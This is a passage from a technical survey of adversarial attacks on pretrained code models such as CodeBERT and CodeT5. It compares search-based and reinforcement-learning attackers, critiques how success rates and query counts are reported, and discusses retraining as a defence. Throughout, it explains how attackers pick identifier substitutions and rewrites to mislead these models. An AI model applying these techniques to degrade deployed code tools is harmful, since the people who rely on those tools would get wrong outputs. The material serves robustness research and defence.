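| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 19.76 | 10.88 | 88.3 | 204.5 | 2.6 |

CodeT5 lost the least quality in translation and repair. Jha and Reddy attribute its robustness to the pretraining task in which it recovers hidden identifiers.

A successful attack may leave the output usable. On repair, more than 99 per cent of attacks succeeded, but CodeBLEU fell by only 8 to 10 points. An attack counts as a success once quality has dropped by the threshold φ, but Jha and Reddy don't include its value in their list of settings. The damage also varies with the programming language. They write that CodeAttack cut BLEU by almost half in summarisation. That is roughly true for PHP, but on Java functions CodeBERT's score fell only from 17.65 to 14.69, or about 17 per cent.

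Jha and Reddy compared CodeAttack with two attacks designed for ordinary text. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, and BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT, a masked language model trained on ordinary text. CodeAttack had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries in all nine cases of their main comparison. BERT-Attack lowered quality more in three of them, but on repair it changed about 15 tokens per function, compared with about 2 for CodeAttack. Both are weak baselines, though. TextFooler, for example, replaced the C# keywords `public override void` with `audiences revoked canceling`. Jha and Reddy left out ALERT and MHM, which were designed for code, but mainly for classification tasks.

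The query counts look too low. The average C# function in the translation data has about 46 tokens, so hiding each token once to rank them should take about 46 queries before the attacker tries any substitutes. The published averages for translation from C# are between 21 and 37. Perhaps they exclude the ranking queries, or perhaps the attacked functions were shorter than average. If they exclude the ranking queries, an attack on CodeBERT takes about 46 + 26 = 72 queries per function instead of 26.

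### Code-like programs that no longer work

CodeAttack's filters check that a substitute looks like code, but not that the program still does the same thing. Replacing `+` with `-` leaves the number of operators unchanged, and replacing 0 with 1 swaps one number for another, so both changes pass. The attacker also replaces a single occurrence of a token, whereas a proper renaming would change every occurrence.

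In one published example, CodeAttack changes a parameter's type from `byte` to `bytes`, which won't compile unless the project defines a type called `bytes`. In another, the loop header `for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)` becomes `for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)`, which isn't valid C#.

Three people checked a random sample of the adversarial programs by hand. They judged the syntax correct in 70 per cent of the C# programs, 60 per cent of the Java programs and 76 per cent of the Python programs. These rates are higher than those for the two text attacks. Some of the valid programs presumably behaved differently from the originals, which a syntax check can't detect.

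Jha and Reddy's defence is that these models process code much as people read it, through names and comments, without running it. In their view, a model should cope with the equivalent of a typing error. Three annotators rated how well they understood the changed programs, and the average was 4.14 out of 5. When shown a mixture of original and changed programs, the annotators labelled 72.1 per cent as original. If half of the mixture was original, they mistook at least 44 per cent of the changed programs for originals.

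Testing with typing errors is useful, but the inputs aren't adversarial examples as defined here, because changing the input may also change the correct answer. For example, a faithful translation of the function with `bytes` would contain the same odd type. In repair, the attacker may make the task harder by adding a second bug to an already buggy function.

Some of the attacks made the model's output clearly wrong. For one Java function, the summary changed from a sensible phrase to "dddddsssss". But the changed function no longer had a return type, so this example shows how the model handles broken Java rather than equivalent Java.

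### Training the list of substitutes

CodeAttack takes its substitutes from a version of CodeBERT that is not adapted to the victim model. CodeBERT suggests tokens that are likely in the context, and the attacker has to test which ones degrade the victim's output. Reinforcement learning can adjust these suggestions to a particular victim.

*RL-ATTACK* trains an attacker to replace tokens in ordinary text. It starts from BERT, which has about 109.5 million parameters, and trains only 0.6 million of them, in a small layer that converts BERT's representation of each position into a probability for each of 30,522 possible tokens. This layer already produces sensible substitutes before training, so the attacker doesn't have to learn from rewards alone which words fit a sentence.

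During training, the software picks random positions in a text and samples a replacement for each one from the policy. It sends the result to the victim and computes the reward

r = α(c₀ − c₁) + (1 − α)sim

where c₀ and c₁ are the victim's probabilities for the true label before and after the change, sim is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, and α sets the balance between them. A policy-gradient update then makes well-rewarded replacements more likely. Because c₀ and c₁ refer to the true label, the attacker needs labels during training as well as for the evaluation.

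The update subtracts no baseline from the reward, which is usually positive because similarity is usually high. A replacement can therefore become more likely even if it had no effect on the victim. More effective replacements still gain more on average, but a baseline would make the learning less noisy. *RL-ATTACK* also tried applying a function that limits extreme values to the confidence drop, and giving more weight to drops on texts where the victim had been confident, but neither was consistently better than the plain drop.

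At attack time, *RL-ATTACK* goes back to a greedy search much like CodeAttack's. It hides each token to find the influential ones, then tries the policy's most likely substitutes at those positions. Training therefore improves the list of substitutes but doesn't remove the ranking queries. This is practical for short sentences, but 20 queries would be too few to rank the tokens in the average C# function in CodeAttack's translation data.

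### CARL

According to Chen and colleagues, CARL's encoder and the layer that predicts changes both start from the masked version of CodeBERT, much as *RL-ATTACK* starts from BERT. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the attacker using the rewards for effectiveness and code quality mentioned earlier.

The main difference is that CARL predicts its changes in one step at attack time instead of searching for them, which Chen and colleagues say makes it much faster than search-based attacks. Its victim models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder (another pretrained code model) and CodeGeeX2, a much larger model that generates code. The first three are also CodeAttack's main victims, so a direct comparison should be possible.

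Chen and colleagues report that CARL achieves higher success rates while maintaining code quality, but they don't give success rates, query counts or running times, or say how much each reward contributes. Their account supports the claim that a trained policy can attack these tasks, but it isn't enough to estimate how much better the policy is than CodeAttack.

### What a policy saves and what it costs

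Consider an attack on a model that translates C# functions of 46 tokens. With greedy search, each attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker hides each token in turn and queries the victim, which takes 46 queries.
2. It generates substitutes for the most influential tokens with its own model, which takes none.
3. It tries the substitutes on the victim, which takes about 26 queries if the published CodeAttack count covers only this step.

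A one-step policy reads the function once and returns a changed version. This uses the attacker's own network, so it takes some computation but no queries. The attacker then needs one query to check whether the attack worked. On 1,000 functions, greedy search makes about 72,000 queries and the policy makes 1,000.

But the policy has to be trained first. Suppose training makes five passes over 10,000 functions and tries one changed version of each function per pass. That takes 50,000 queries, plus 10,000 for the victim's output on the original functions. Training the policy and attacking 1,000 functions would then take 61,000 queries, not much less than the 72,000 for greedy search. For 500 functions, greedy search would need far fewer queries, 36,000 against 60,500. The training figures are invented, and CARL may need many more queries or far fewer.

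A policy is more attractive for longer functions, because ranking takes one query per token while the policy processes the function once. On the PHP summarisation task, CodeAttack used over 200 queries per function against CodeBERT. A policy is also more attractive when someone tests the same victim repeatedly, for instance on new code every week, but less so if the victim changes often, because a policy trained on one version may work poorly on the next.

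A single prediction from the policy may also be less effective than a search. If a replacement fails, greedy search tries another, and each attempt provides information about that particular function. A tester can draw more samples from the policy at one query each, but if the policy's predictions are wrong for that function, the new samples will probably be similar to the failed one.

*RL-ATTACK* doesn't count training queries, on the grounds that it trains against models that take little compute and run offline. This is reasonable for developers testing their own models, since extra queries only use computing time. If the target is a paid service or one that limits queries, training queries may take up the largest share of the budget or query limit.

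An attack can also avoid ranking queries without reinforcement learning. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) ranks words partly by using a separate attention model, which scores all the words in one pass. *Explain2Attack* (2020) learns importance scores without using the victim's output, so the number of ranking queries doesn't grow with the length of the text. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) found in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* that adding some information from the victim to a learned ranking raised the success rate and lowered the average number of queries. These attacks are for ordinary text, but the same idea could remove most of CodeAttack's ranking queries. If CARL needs fewer queries than CodeAttack, part of the difference may come from avoiding ranking queries, which can be done without a learned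 policy.

### Similar code is not equivalent code

Chen and colleagues don't define CARL's quality reward, so it is unclear whether the policy learns to preserve what programs do. The reward could compare the text of the original and modified programs, use a language model to rate how natural the new code looks, or run tests. Of these, only running tests checks behaviour.

Similarity can be worse than useless as a substitute for a behaviour check. The example below uses *RL-ATTACK*'s reward with α = 0.5 and invented similarity values, and assumes that each of the two changes lowers the victim's confidence by 0.5.

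| Change | Similarity | Reward | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `i < n` with `i <= n` in a loop over an array | 0.99 | 0.745 | No |
| Rename `buffer` to `queue` in all four places | 0.90 | 0.700 | Yes |

The reward is higher for the change that breaks the program, because it alters less text. A fluency score wouldn't help, since `i <= n` is ordinary code. If `n` is the length of the array, the new loop reads past the end, and a defect detector that now reports a vulnerability is correct. The attacker still gets a high reward, because the edit is small and has a large effect on the output, as is true of many real bugs.

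CodeAttack's measure of consistency has the same weakness. It compares the original and changed programs with CodeBLEU, and the function in which `byte` became `bytes` scored 91.69 out of 100.

Another difficulty is that a policy like *RL-ATTACK*'s chooses the replacement at each position independently, which suits a sentence but not a variable that occurs several times. Suppose `buffer` occurs four times and the policy gives `queue` and `list` a probability of 0.5 each at every occurrence. All four replacements then match with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so seven times out of eight the program has a mixture of names. The attacker can avoid this by choosing one new name per variable and applying it everywhere.

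### Earlier learned attacks on ordinary text

Learned word replacement is older than CARL. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, used reinforcement learning to learn from past attacks and so make fewer queries. They report that their attack was more successful and efficient than those they compared it with, on tasks such as sentiment analysis. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022) used a policy gradient to fine-tune a model that paraphrases whole sentences. Paraphrasing allows more varied changes than replacing single words, but on code it would give the attacker many more ways to alter a program's behaviour.

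*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains an attacker that can reuse what it finds across texts, whereas most text attacks treat each text separately. It identifies the words that matter across a whole dataset by deleting each word and measuring the average change in the victim model's score. A PPO agent then chooses a word, an operation and a replacement, and the software applies the change to every text that contains the word and that the victim still classifies correctly. The operations include replacing a letter with a similar-looking one, omitting a letter, substituting a synonym and writing a number as a word.

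Most of these changes would damage code. Leaving a letter out of `return` stops a program from compiling, and writing 8 as `eight` turns a constant into an undeclared name. But ReinforceBug has two safeguards that would suit a code attacker. It marks some items as unchangeable, such as web addresses in spam messages, because altering them would defeat the message's purpose. It also uses an action mask to prevent the agent from choosing actions that aren't currently valid. A code attacker could use such a mask to block changes to keywords, operators and constants and allow only the renaming of local variables.

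Before it queries the victim, ReinforceBug discards candidates that have too many spelling or grammar errors or too little similarity to the original. A successful candidate then earns

r = (relative drop in confidence + similarity) / (spelling errors + grammar errors + share of words changed)

with both kinds of error measured relative to the text's length. The software averages this over the candidates. Suppose a change lowers confidence by 60 per cent, keeps a similarity of 0.9 and causes no errors. If it affects one word in a ten-word message, the reward is 1.5 / 0.1 = 15. If it affects one word in a hundred-word message, the reward is 150. A step that makes progress without succeeding earns at most 1. The division discourages unnecessary changes, but it also gives long texts much more influence on training than short ones. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid most of this imbalance.

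Sabir and colleagues tested ReinforceBug on classifiers for spam emails, spam tweets, toxic comments and product reviews. They report that it was on average 10 per cent more successful than TextFooler. Some of this modest gain may come from ReinforceBug's wider range of changes rather than from learning, because TextFooler only substitutes synonyms.

The adversarial texts also misled other models, with an average success rate of 46 per cent. For each dataset, Sabir and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional and recurrent network, attacked the most accurate one and tried the resulting texts on the other three. This suggests that an attacker trained on an available model could often mislead a different one, at least when both models learned from the same data. But Sabir and colleagues left out BERT because it performed poorly on their noisy datasets, so the result is weak evidence about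 transfer between Transformers such as CodeBERT and CodeT5.

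## Counting successes and comparing with search that learns nothing

Whether a trained attacker such as CARL beats ordinary search depends on how experimenters count successes and which searches they compare it with. Published experiments differ widely on both.

### What the denominator leaves out

The denominator of an attack success rate contains only the inputs that the victim handled correctly before the attack. Suppose a defect detector classifies 650 of 1,000 functions correctly, and the attack then flips 640 of those 650 answers. The success rate is 640 / 650 = 98.5 per cent, but the detector was already weak before the attack. It was right on only 65 per cent of the functions, and random guessing would be right on about 50 per cent if half of them are defective.

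Two other figures help to put the success rate in context. If a is the model's accuracy on unchanged inputs and s is the success rate, then

share of all inputs turned from right to wrong = a × s

accuracy under attack = a × (1 − s)

In the example, these are 64 and 1 per cent. A tester who ignored the starting condition would add the 350 original errors to the 640 flips and report a success rate of 99 per cent.

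STRIKE's results on vulnerability detection resemble this example. Duan and colleagues report accuracies of 63.6 to 65.2 per cent for their three victim models and success rates of about 98 to 99 per cent. STRIKE flipped about 1,722 of the CodeBERT model's 1,742 correct answers. It changed the model's answer to "harmless" for 99.2 per cent of the correctly classified vulnerable functions and to "vulnerable" for 98.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The model therefore doesn't default to one answer on unfamiliar code.

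The table compares this with STRIKE's attack on a CodeBERT clone detector.

| CodeBERT under STRIKE (%) | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 96.3 | 63.8 |
| Attack success rate | 42.0 | 98.9 |
| All inputs turned from right to wrong | 40.4 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy under attack | 55.9 | 0.7 |

The success rates differ by 57 percentage points, but the shares of all inputs differ by only 23. The weaker model probably got many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so a small change could reverse them. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CodeBERT vulnerability detector was 98.7 per cent accurate, yet the renaming attack MHM succeeded on 57 per cent of the programs it attacked.

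Experimenters may also leave out programs that an attack can't change. Yang and colleagues count only programs with at least one local variable, because ALERT has nothing to rename in the others. If 50 of the 650 correctly classified functions have no local variables and a renaming attack flips 300, its success rate is 50 per cent under their rule and 46 per cent if all 650 count. An attack that also changes structure could change all 650, so a fair comparison has to use the same programs for both attacks.

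### When a summary counts as wrong

For summarisation, Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the BLEU-4 score of the victim's summary falls to zero. The basic formula is

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where pₙ is the share of the summary's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for short summaries. If no four-word sequence matches, p₄ is zero and so is the whole score, however many single words match.

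Take the reference "returns the index of the first matching element" and two possible summaries.

| Summary | Correct? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the position of the first match | Yes | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| returns the index of the last matching element | No | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |

An attack counts as a success if the victim writes the first summary and as a failure if it writes the second, even though the first summary is right and the second is wrong.

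The meaning of a zero score also depends on the version of BLEU. Some versions add a small number to the match counts for longer word sequences, so the score is zero only if the summary and the reference share no words. Du and colleagues describe a zero score as no match, while Duan and colleagues describe it as a loss of four-word overlap and acknowledge that it may not reflect a change in meaning.

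The starting scores are low too. Duan and colleagues use only functions whose original summary scores above zero, but the models they attack average 19 to 20 points out of 100. Many summaries probably share only a phrase or two with the reference, so an attack can succeed by making the summary lose that phrase.

This makes it hard to compare tasks. Du and colleagues tested five attacks, which averaged 52 per cent success on summarisation and 23 to 24 per cent on the two classification tasks. They conclude that code models are less robust when generating text, but some of the difference may come from the success criterion. To find out how much, someone would have to read a sample of the zero-scoring summaries and judge how many are wrong.

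### Searches that start afresh on each program

The main alternatives to a learned attacker use the victim model's outputs to guide a search, and they start from scratch on each program. Most of them only rename identifiers.

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced MHM, short for Metropolis-Hastings modifier. (MHM, CloneGen and RNNS, described below, are different attacks whose first authors are all named Zhang.) At each step, MHM picks a variable at random, picks a new name, and uses the victim's label and confidence to decide whether to keep the change. Metropolis-Hastings sampling always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a step backwards, which helps the search leave dead ends. Suppose the attacker prefers programs on which the victim gives more probability to wrong answers, and a renaming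 lowers that probability from 0.30 to 0.20. The simplest version of the rule accepts the renaming with probability 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

ALERT first runs a greedy search. To rank the variables, it replaces each occurrence of a variable with an "unknown" token, measures how far the victim model's confidence in the correct answer falls, and adds up the drops for each variable. It then goes through the variables from most to least important, tries up to 30 new names for each, and keeps the name that lowers confidence most. If the answer still hasn't changed after the last variable, ALERT starts a genetic search.

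Each candidate in the genetic search is a list of renamings, such as `a` to `x` and `b` to `y`. ALERT builds the first candidates from the best names the greedy search found. Each round, it creates 64 new candidates by combining two lists or changing one name at random, and keeps those that lower confidence most. The number of rounds is five times the number of variables, with a minimum of ten. For a function with five variables, the greedy search therefore tries at most 5 × 30 = 150 programs, and the genetic search up to 25 × 64 = 1,600 more.

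The second stage adds few successes for the extra queries it uses. Across three tasks on CodeBERT, Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 34.3 per cent for the greedy search alone and 39.1 per cent for both stages. The full attack uses about 2.9 times as many queries as the greedy search, calculated from the query reductions they report relative to MHM.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, wanted to search a much larger set of real variable names without testing each one on the victim. Their attack, RNNS, converts every name into a vector with an encoder E, so that names used in similar ways lie close together. When a new name lowers the victim's confidence, RNNS computes the step from the previous name to the new one and updates a running average d of such steps:

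d ← (1 − α)d + α[E(new) − E(previous)]

RNNS then looks near the point E(new) + d and tests the 60 closest names that are also similar to the original in meaning and length. Suppose α is 0.2, as in the RNNS experiments, and replacing `count` with `total` was the first change to help. RNNS then starts from the vector for `total` and moves a fifth of the distance between `count` and `total`, continuing in the same direction. It learns a little from experience this way, but it resets the running average to zero for the next variable.

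RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 victim models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and used the fewest queries on eight. The researchers also gave the set of names that RNNS used to two attacks designed for ordinary text. One was particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far. On a CodeBERT defect detector, it succeeded on 63.6 per cent of programs with 3,945 queries each, compared with 69.2 per cent and 588 queries for RNNS. Since the names were the same, the search method explains the difference.

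ITGen, published by Huang, Sun and Yan in 2025, uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the queries made so far, predicts how the victim model will respond to untried combinations of names, and then queries combinations that look promising or whose predicted results are very uncertain. According to Duan and colleagues, ITGen also reduces the number of queries by estimating how much each variable matters and testing a varied set of combinations at a time.

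### Tree search as reinforcement learning without a lasting policy

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked models that identify who wrote a program. They used Monte Carlo tree search to choose a series of rewrites that don't change what the program does, and tested the attack on code from 204 programmers.

In such a search, the original program is the root of a tree and each branch is a rewrite. The software follows promising branches, adds a new rewrite at the end, tries some further changes and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every branch it followed. A common rule for choosing a branch is to maximise

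average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current program, n is the number of times the software has tried this branch, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c = 0.5 and N = 12. A loop conversion has averaged 0.30 in ten tries and a declaration split 0.25 in two. The conversion scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and the split 0.25 + 0.56 = 0.81, so the software tries the split next, because it knows less about it.

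This search resembles reinforcement learning in that the states are programs, the actions are rewrites, and a branch's average score estimates how well the attack will go after that rewrite, as Q(s, a) does in Q-learning. But the search starts each new program with an empty tree and doesn't reuse these averages, even if the same loop conversion worked on the last hundred programs. A network trained on finished trees to predict good branches in new programs would be a policy, and an attack that used it would no longer be an untrained search.

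### Five attacks compared in 2023

Du and colleagues ran five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three small pretrained models that they fine-tuned for each task. The attacks were MHM, ALERT, ACCENT, WIR-Random and StyleTransfer. ACCENT picks substitutes with similar meanings. WIR-Random ranks variables by importance, much as ALERT does, then replaces them with random names. StyleTransfer is their own combination of common structural changes, and it tries up to 500 rewritten versions of each program. The success rates below are averaged over the three models, and the query counts over all models and tasks.

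| Attack | Clone detection (%) | Vulnerability detection (%) | Summarisation (%) | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6 | 37.3 | 90.6 | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6 | 17.8 | 64.9 | 213 |
| ACCENT | 32.3 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 160 |
| ALERT | 10.1 | 8.8 | 42.2 | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 446 |

WIR-Random succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT overall, with about a ninth of the queries. But ALERT uses more natural names, which gives it fewer to choose from. In general, attacks with higher success rates produced less natural programs. Du and colleagues suggest that strange names make a program unlike the code the victim model was trained on.

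The choice of names also helps explain why results for MHM and ALERT differ between studies. All three studies in the next table attacked a CodeBERT clone detector and used the same numbers of training and test pairs.

| Study | MHM success (%) | ALERT success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, who gave MHM the same names as ALERT | 20.1 | 27.8 |
| Du and colleagues | 47.1 | 14.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, who introduced RNNS | 39.7 | 28.7 |

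ALERT did better only when both attacks used its list. Its success rate also fell by almost half in Du and colleagues' experiment, where its list and settings were supposedly unchanged. The cause could be a differently trained victim model or a detail of the software, so comparing a new attack's success rate with an old attack's figure copied from another paper is unreliable.

Du and colleagues then used their findings to design BeamAttack. They had measured how often renaming succeeded inside `for` loops, `if` statements and other contexts, and BeamAttack starts with the contexts where it succeeded most often. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates at each step instead of one. BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT in all 18 comparisons.

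BeamAttack therefore carries a rule from one program to the next, although people, rather than a training algorithm, worked it out. Du and colleagues derived the rule from attacks on three datasets and tested BeamAttack on the same three, which may have inflated the result. BeamAttack also kept its advantage over ALERT on three new datasets. The researchers' query counts don't include the attacks they used to derive the rule.

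### STRIKE and its rivals in 2026

STRIKE changes a program's structure first and renames identifiers only if the attack still hasn't succeeded. It splits the program into blocks and uses a language model to write ten versions of each block. Of the versions that parse, it keeps up to five that are most similar to the original. It first tests three changed programs on the victim model. If one of them lowers the victim's confidence, STRIKE builds new candidates from the best one. After two unsuccessful batches, it tests fewer candidates at a time, and eventually it moves on to the next kind of change. It inserts dead code first, then rewrites control structures, then reorders statements.

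Duan and colleagues compared STRIKE with four other attacks on clone detection. The figures are averages over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack | What it changes | How it searches | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | Structure and names | Step by step, with rewrites from a language model | 35.5 |
| CODA | Structure and names | Towards programs from another class | 24.6 |
| ITGen | Names | Bayesian optimisation | 20.7 |
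| ALERT | Names | Greedy, then genetic | 17.9 |
| BeamAttack | Names | Beam search | 14.2 |

STRIKE also had the highest success rate on vulnerability detection, at 98.5 per cent compared with 93.3 for CODA, and on summarisation, at 73.5 per cent compared with 48.4 for ALERT. None of the attacks it was compared with uses a learned attacker, and nor do any of the five that Du and colleagues compared. The results therefore can't be used to rank STRIKE against CARL or CloneGen. CloneGen's attacker was itself compared only with searches that got no feedback from a detector.

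BeamAttack came last in Duan and colleagues' comparison, behind ALERT, although it had beaten ALERT in every one of Du and colleagues' tests. The order is reversed even for CodeGPT on clone detection, which both studies include. Duan and colleagues ran each rival attack with its authors' software and recommended settings. This is a reasonable way to avoid weakening a rival by accident, but it gives the attacks different query budgets as well as different rewrites.

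STRIKE's structural changes account for only part of its advantage over ALERT. When Duan and colleagues switched these changes off, STRIKE's average success on CodeGPT over the three tasks fell from 65.9 to 53.2 per cent, still above ALERT's 38.3 per cent. When they switched off renaming instead, STRIKE's success fell to 29.3 per cent, so renaming contributes more than the structural changes.

ALERT's success rates on the vulnerability task add to the doubt about whether the task really used the Juliet suite, because they are close to its rates on the functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. Duan and colleagues report 50.5 per cent against CodeBERT and 76.4 per cent against CodeT5. In the RNNS experiments, the rates on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions were 52.3 and 76.7 per cent. On the Java part of Juliet, however, Du and colleagues found that ALERT succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against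 each of their three models.

### Terms of a fair test

A learned attacker and an untrained search should be allowed the same rewrites, including the same candidate names. When the RNNS experiments removed the limits on a new name's length and similarity, success against a CodeBERT model that identifies authors rose from 73.4 to 91.7 per cent with the same search method. Whether an attack may rename functions also matters. When restricted to changing one name in a method's header, where the method's own name appears, MHM succeeded 61 per cent of the time on summarisation and 11 per cent on clone detection.

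The attacks being compared also need the same query budget. An average query count is no substitute, because an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the average is low when the victim is easy to fool. It is also low when the attack gives up early. Reporting how many attacks succeed within 20, 100 and 500 queries is more informative. STRIKE's results show how much the budget could matter. When Duan and colleagues replaced its language model, OpenChat-3.5, with GPT-5-nano, the average number of queries per attack on the CodeGPT vulnerability detector dropped from 1,409 to 332, while success fell only from 98.8 to 91.5 per cent.

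Every comparison should include random search with the same rewrites and the same feedback about success. Suppose each random variant of a program has a 1 per cent chance of misleading the victim, independently of the others. Random search then succeeds 18 per cent of the time with 20 tries and 99 per cent of the time with 500. A learned attacker could hardly do better than that with a budget of 500 tries, but any advantage would be easy to see with a budget of 20.

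The test programs have to be new to the policy. In clone detection, the same fragment can appear in many pairs, so a new pair may still contain code the policy saw in training. The experimenter should set aside whole fragments, and preferably whole programming problems, before training starts.

Finally, the experimenter should train the policy several times from different random seeds, because chance events early in training can make two runs of the same algorithm produce quite different attackers. Duan and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and compared the attacks program by program. That is good practice for an untrained search, but for a learned attacker, repeating only the attack would miss the variation between training runs.

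### When training pays for itself

Tian and colleagues say that running the victim model uses more resources than any other part of testing, so the number of queries is a sensible first measure of the resources an attack needs, though not the only one. In Du and colleagues' experiments, StyleTransfer used about a quarter as many queries as MHM but took more than three times as long, because rewriting the programs was slow. STRIKE's query count leaves out the four to five requests it makes to its language model per program.

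The training queries of a learned attacker count too. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training takes one million queries, after which each attack takes 20. An untrained search takes 520 queries per attack. Each use of the policy saves 500, so it breaks even after

1,000,000 / (520 − 20) = 2,000 attacks

The untrained search needs far fewer queries than the policy for a test of 300 functions. But for a test of 50,000, the search needs 26 million queries, while the policy needs two million in total.

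This break-even point assumes that the policy and the search succeed equally often. If the policy succeeds on 40 per cent of programs and the search on 50 per cent, the policy needs about 2,500 attacks before it averages as few queries per success as the search, counting the queries used in training. Tuning also uses queries. An experimenter who trains five policies and keeps the best uses five million, which raises the break-even point to 10,000 attacks if the success rates are equal.

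The choice of comparison method can matter even more. Assuming the same hypothetical number of training queries and the average query counts from Du and colleagues' comparison, the policy would have used fewer total queries than ALERT after about 520 attacks, but it would take about 5,200 attacks to use fewer than WIR-Random.

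## Retraining the model on the attacks

If a rewrite preserves what a program does, the original label usually still applies, so a developer can use a successful attack as training data. The basic procedure has three steps.

1. Attack the model on programs from its training set.
2. Give each rewritten program the same label as the original.
3. Mix the rewritten programs with the ordinary training data and train the model again.

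For example, if renaming `buffer` to `queue` makes a defect detector report a fault in a harmless function, the renamed function goes into the training data with the label "harmless".

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes retraining on the attacks as the main defence against rewritten code, but warns that the model may get worse on ordinary code or remain vulnerable to new attacks. The developer therefore has to test the retrained model on unchanged programs, new attacks of the kind used in training, and other kinds of attack.

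### Training against the worst rewrite

Ordinary training looks for the parameters w that give the lowest average loss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst permitted rewrite of each program:

min_w E[ max L_w(q(P), y) ], with the maximum over q ∈ Qᵏ

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the sequence of rewrites q that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. E is the average over programs P and their labels y.

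Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step would take far too long, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues use several shortcuts. They train against single rewrites instead of sequences of them. They apply the rewrites before training starts and leave blanks for the new names, which they fill using the model's gradient every one or two passes through the data. For each batch of programs, they use the one rewrite that raises the batch's total loss most. To protect performance on ordinary code, they weight the loss on unchanged programs by 0.4 and the loss on rewritten ones by 0.6.

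An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could approximate the inner maximum without gradients. But the worst rewrite depends on the model's weights w, so the attacker would need more training whenever the model changed. CloneGen's learned attacker took a week to produce one set of programs, so five rounds at that speed would take five weeks.

### Why old attacks are an easy test

The quickest way to test a retrained model is to give it the programs that fooled the old one. Yang and colleagues did this after fine-tuning CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on programs generated by ALERT. The test contained only successful attacks, so the original models got every program wrong. After retraining, CodeBERT got 87.59 per cent right and GraphCodeBERT got 92.32 per cent right.

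These figures are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a new attack. Suppose an attack fools the old model on 400 of 1,000 programs, and the retrained model gets 360 of those 400 right, or 90 per cent. If the attacker runs the search again on the same 1,000 programs and finds other names that fool the retrained model on 350 of them, the attack success rate has fallen only from 40 to 35 per cent.

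*XOXO* (2025) reran its attack on models fine-tuned in much the same way as Yang and colleagues' models. The fine-tuning helped CodeT5+ most, reducing the attack's effectiveness by 10.34 percentage points and its efficiency by a factor of about 2.5. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT appeared slightly easier to attack than before, though this may be chance. The attack differs from ALERT, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can score well against old attacks and still have very little protection against new ones.

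A further problem with using old attacks is that, on a task with two possible answers, a model that answers at random gets about half of them right. An increase from 0 to 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that the retrained model has learned anything.

### Training on one rewrite, testing on five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran their attack again on every retrained model. They compared their method with ordinary training and two simpler alternatives. One adds a randomly rewritten copy of each program to the training data. The other chooses the worst kind of rewrite but fills in the names at random. The table gives F1 scores for predicting Java method names.

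| Model and training | Unchanged code | One rewrite | Five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model, ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| Token model, random copies | 38.8 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| Token model, worst rewrite, random names | 40.0 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| Token model, worst rewrite, gradient names | 40.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| code2seq, ordinary | 41.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq, random copies | 42.3 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
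| code2seq, worst rewrite, random names | 42.3 | 28.1 | 22.4 |
| code2seq, worst rewrite, gradient names | 43.6 | 31.6 | 27.3 |

Training against single rewrites more than doubled the token model's score under five rewrites, so the developer may not need to train on long sequences. Training on random copies gave the token model much of the same benefit but did not help code2seq.

Neither model got worse on unchanged code, and on a second Java dataset the token model's score on it rose from 32.3 to 37.8. Training with random names instead raised the score to 38.1, so the improvement probably comes from more varied training data rather than the strength of the attack.

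Across the four datasets, training with gradient-chosen names improved the score under a single rewrite by about 14 points for the token model and 6 for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq benefits less because one rewrite can alter many of the syntax-tree paths it uses as input.

The test is stronger than one based on old attacks, but it uses the same eight transformations as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models would resist other transformations.

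### CloneGen's retrained detectors

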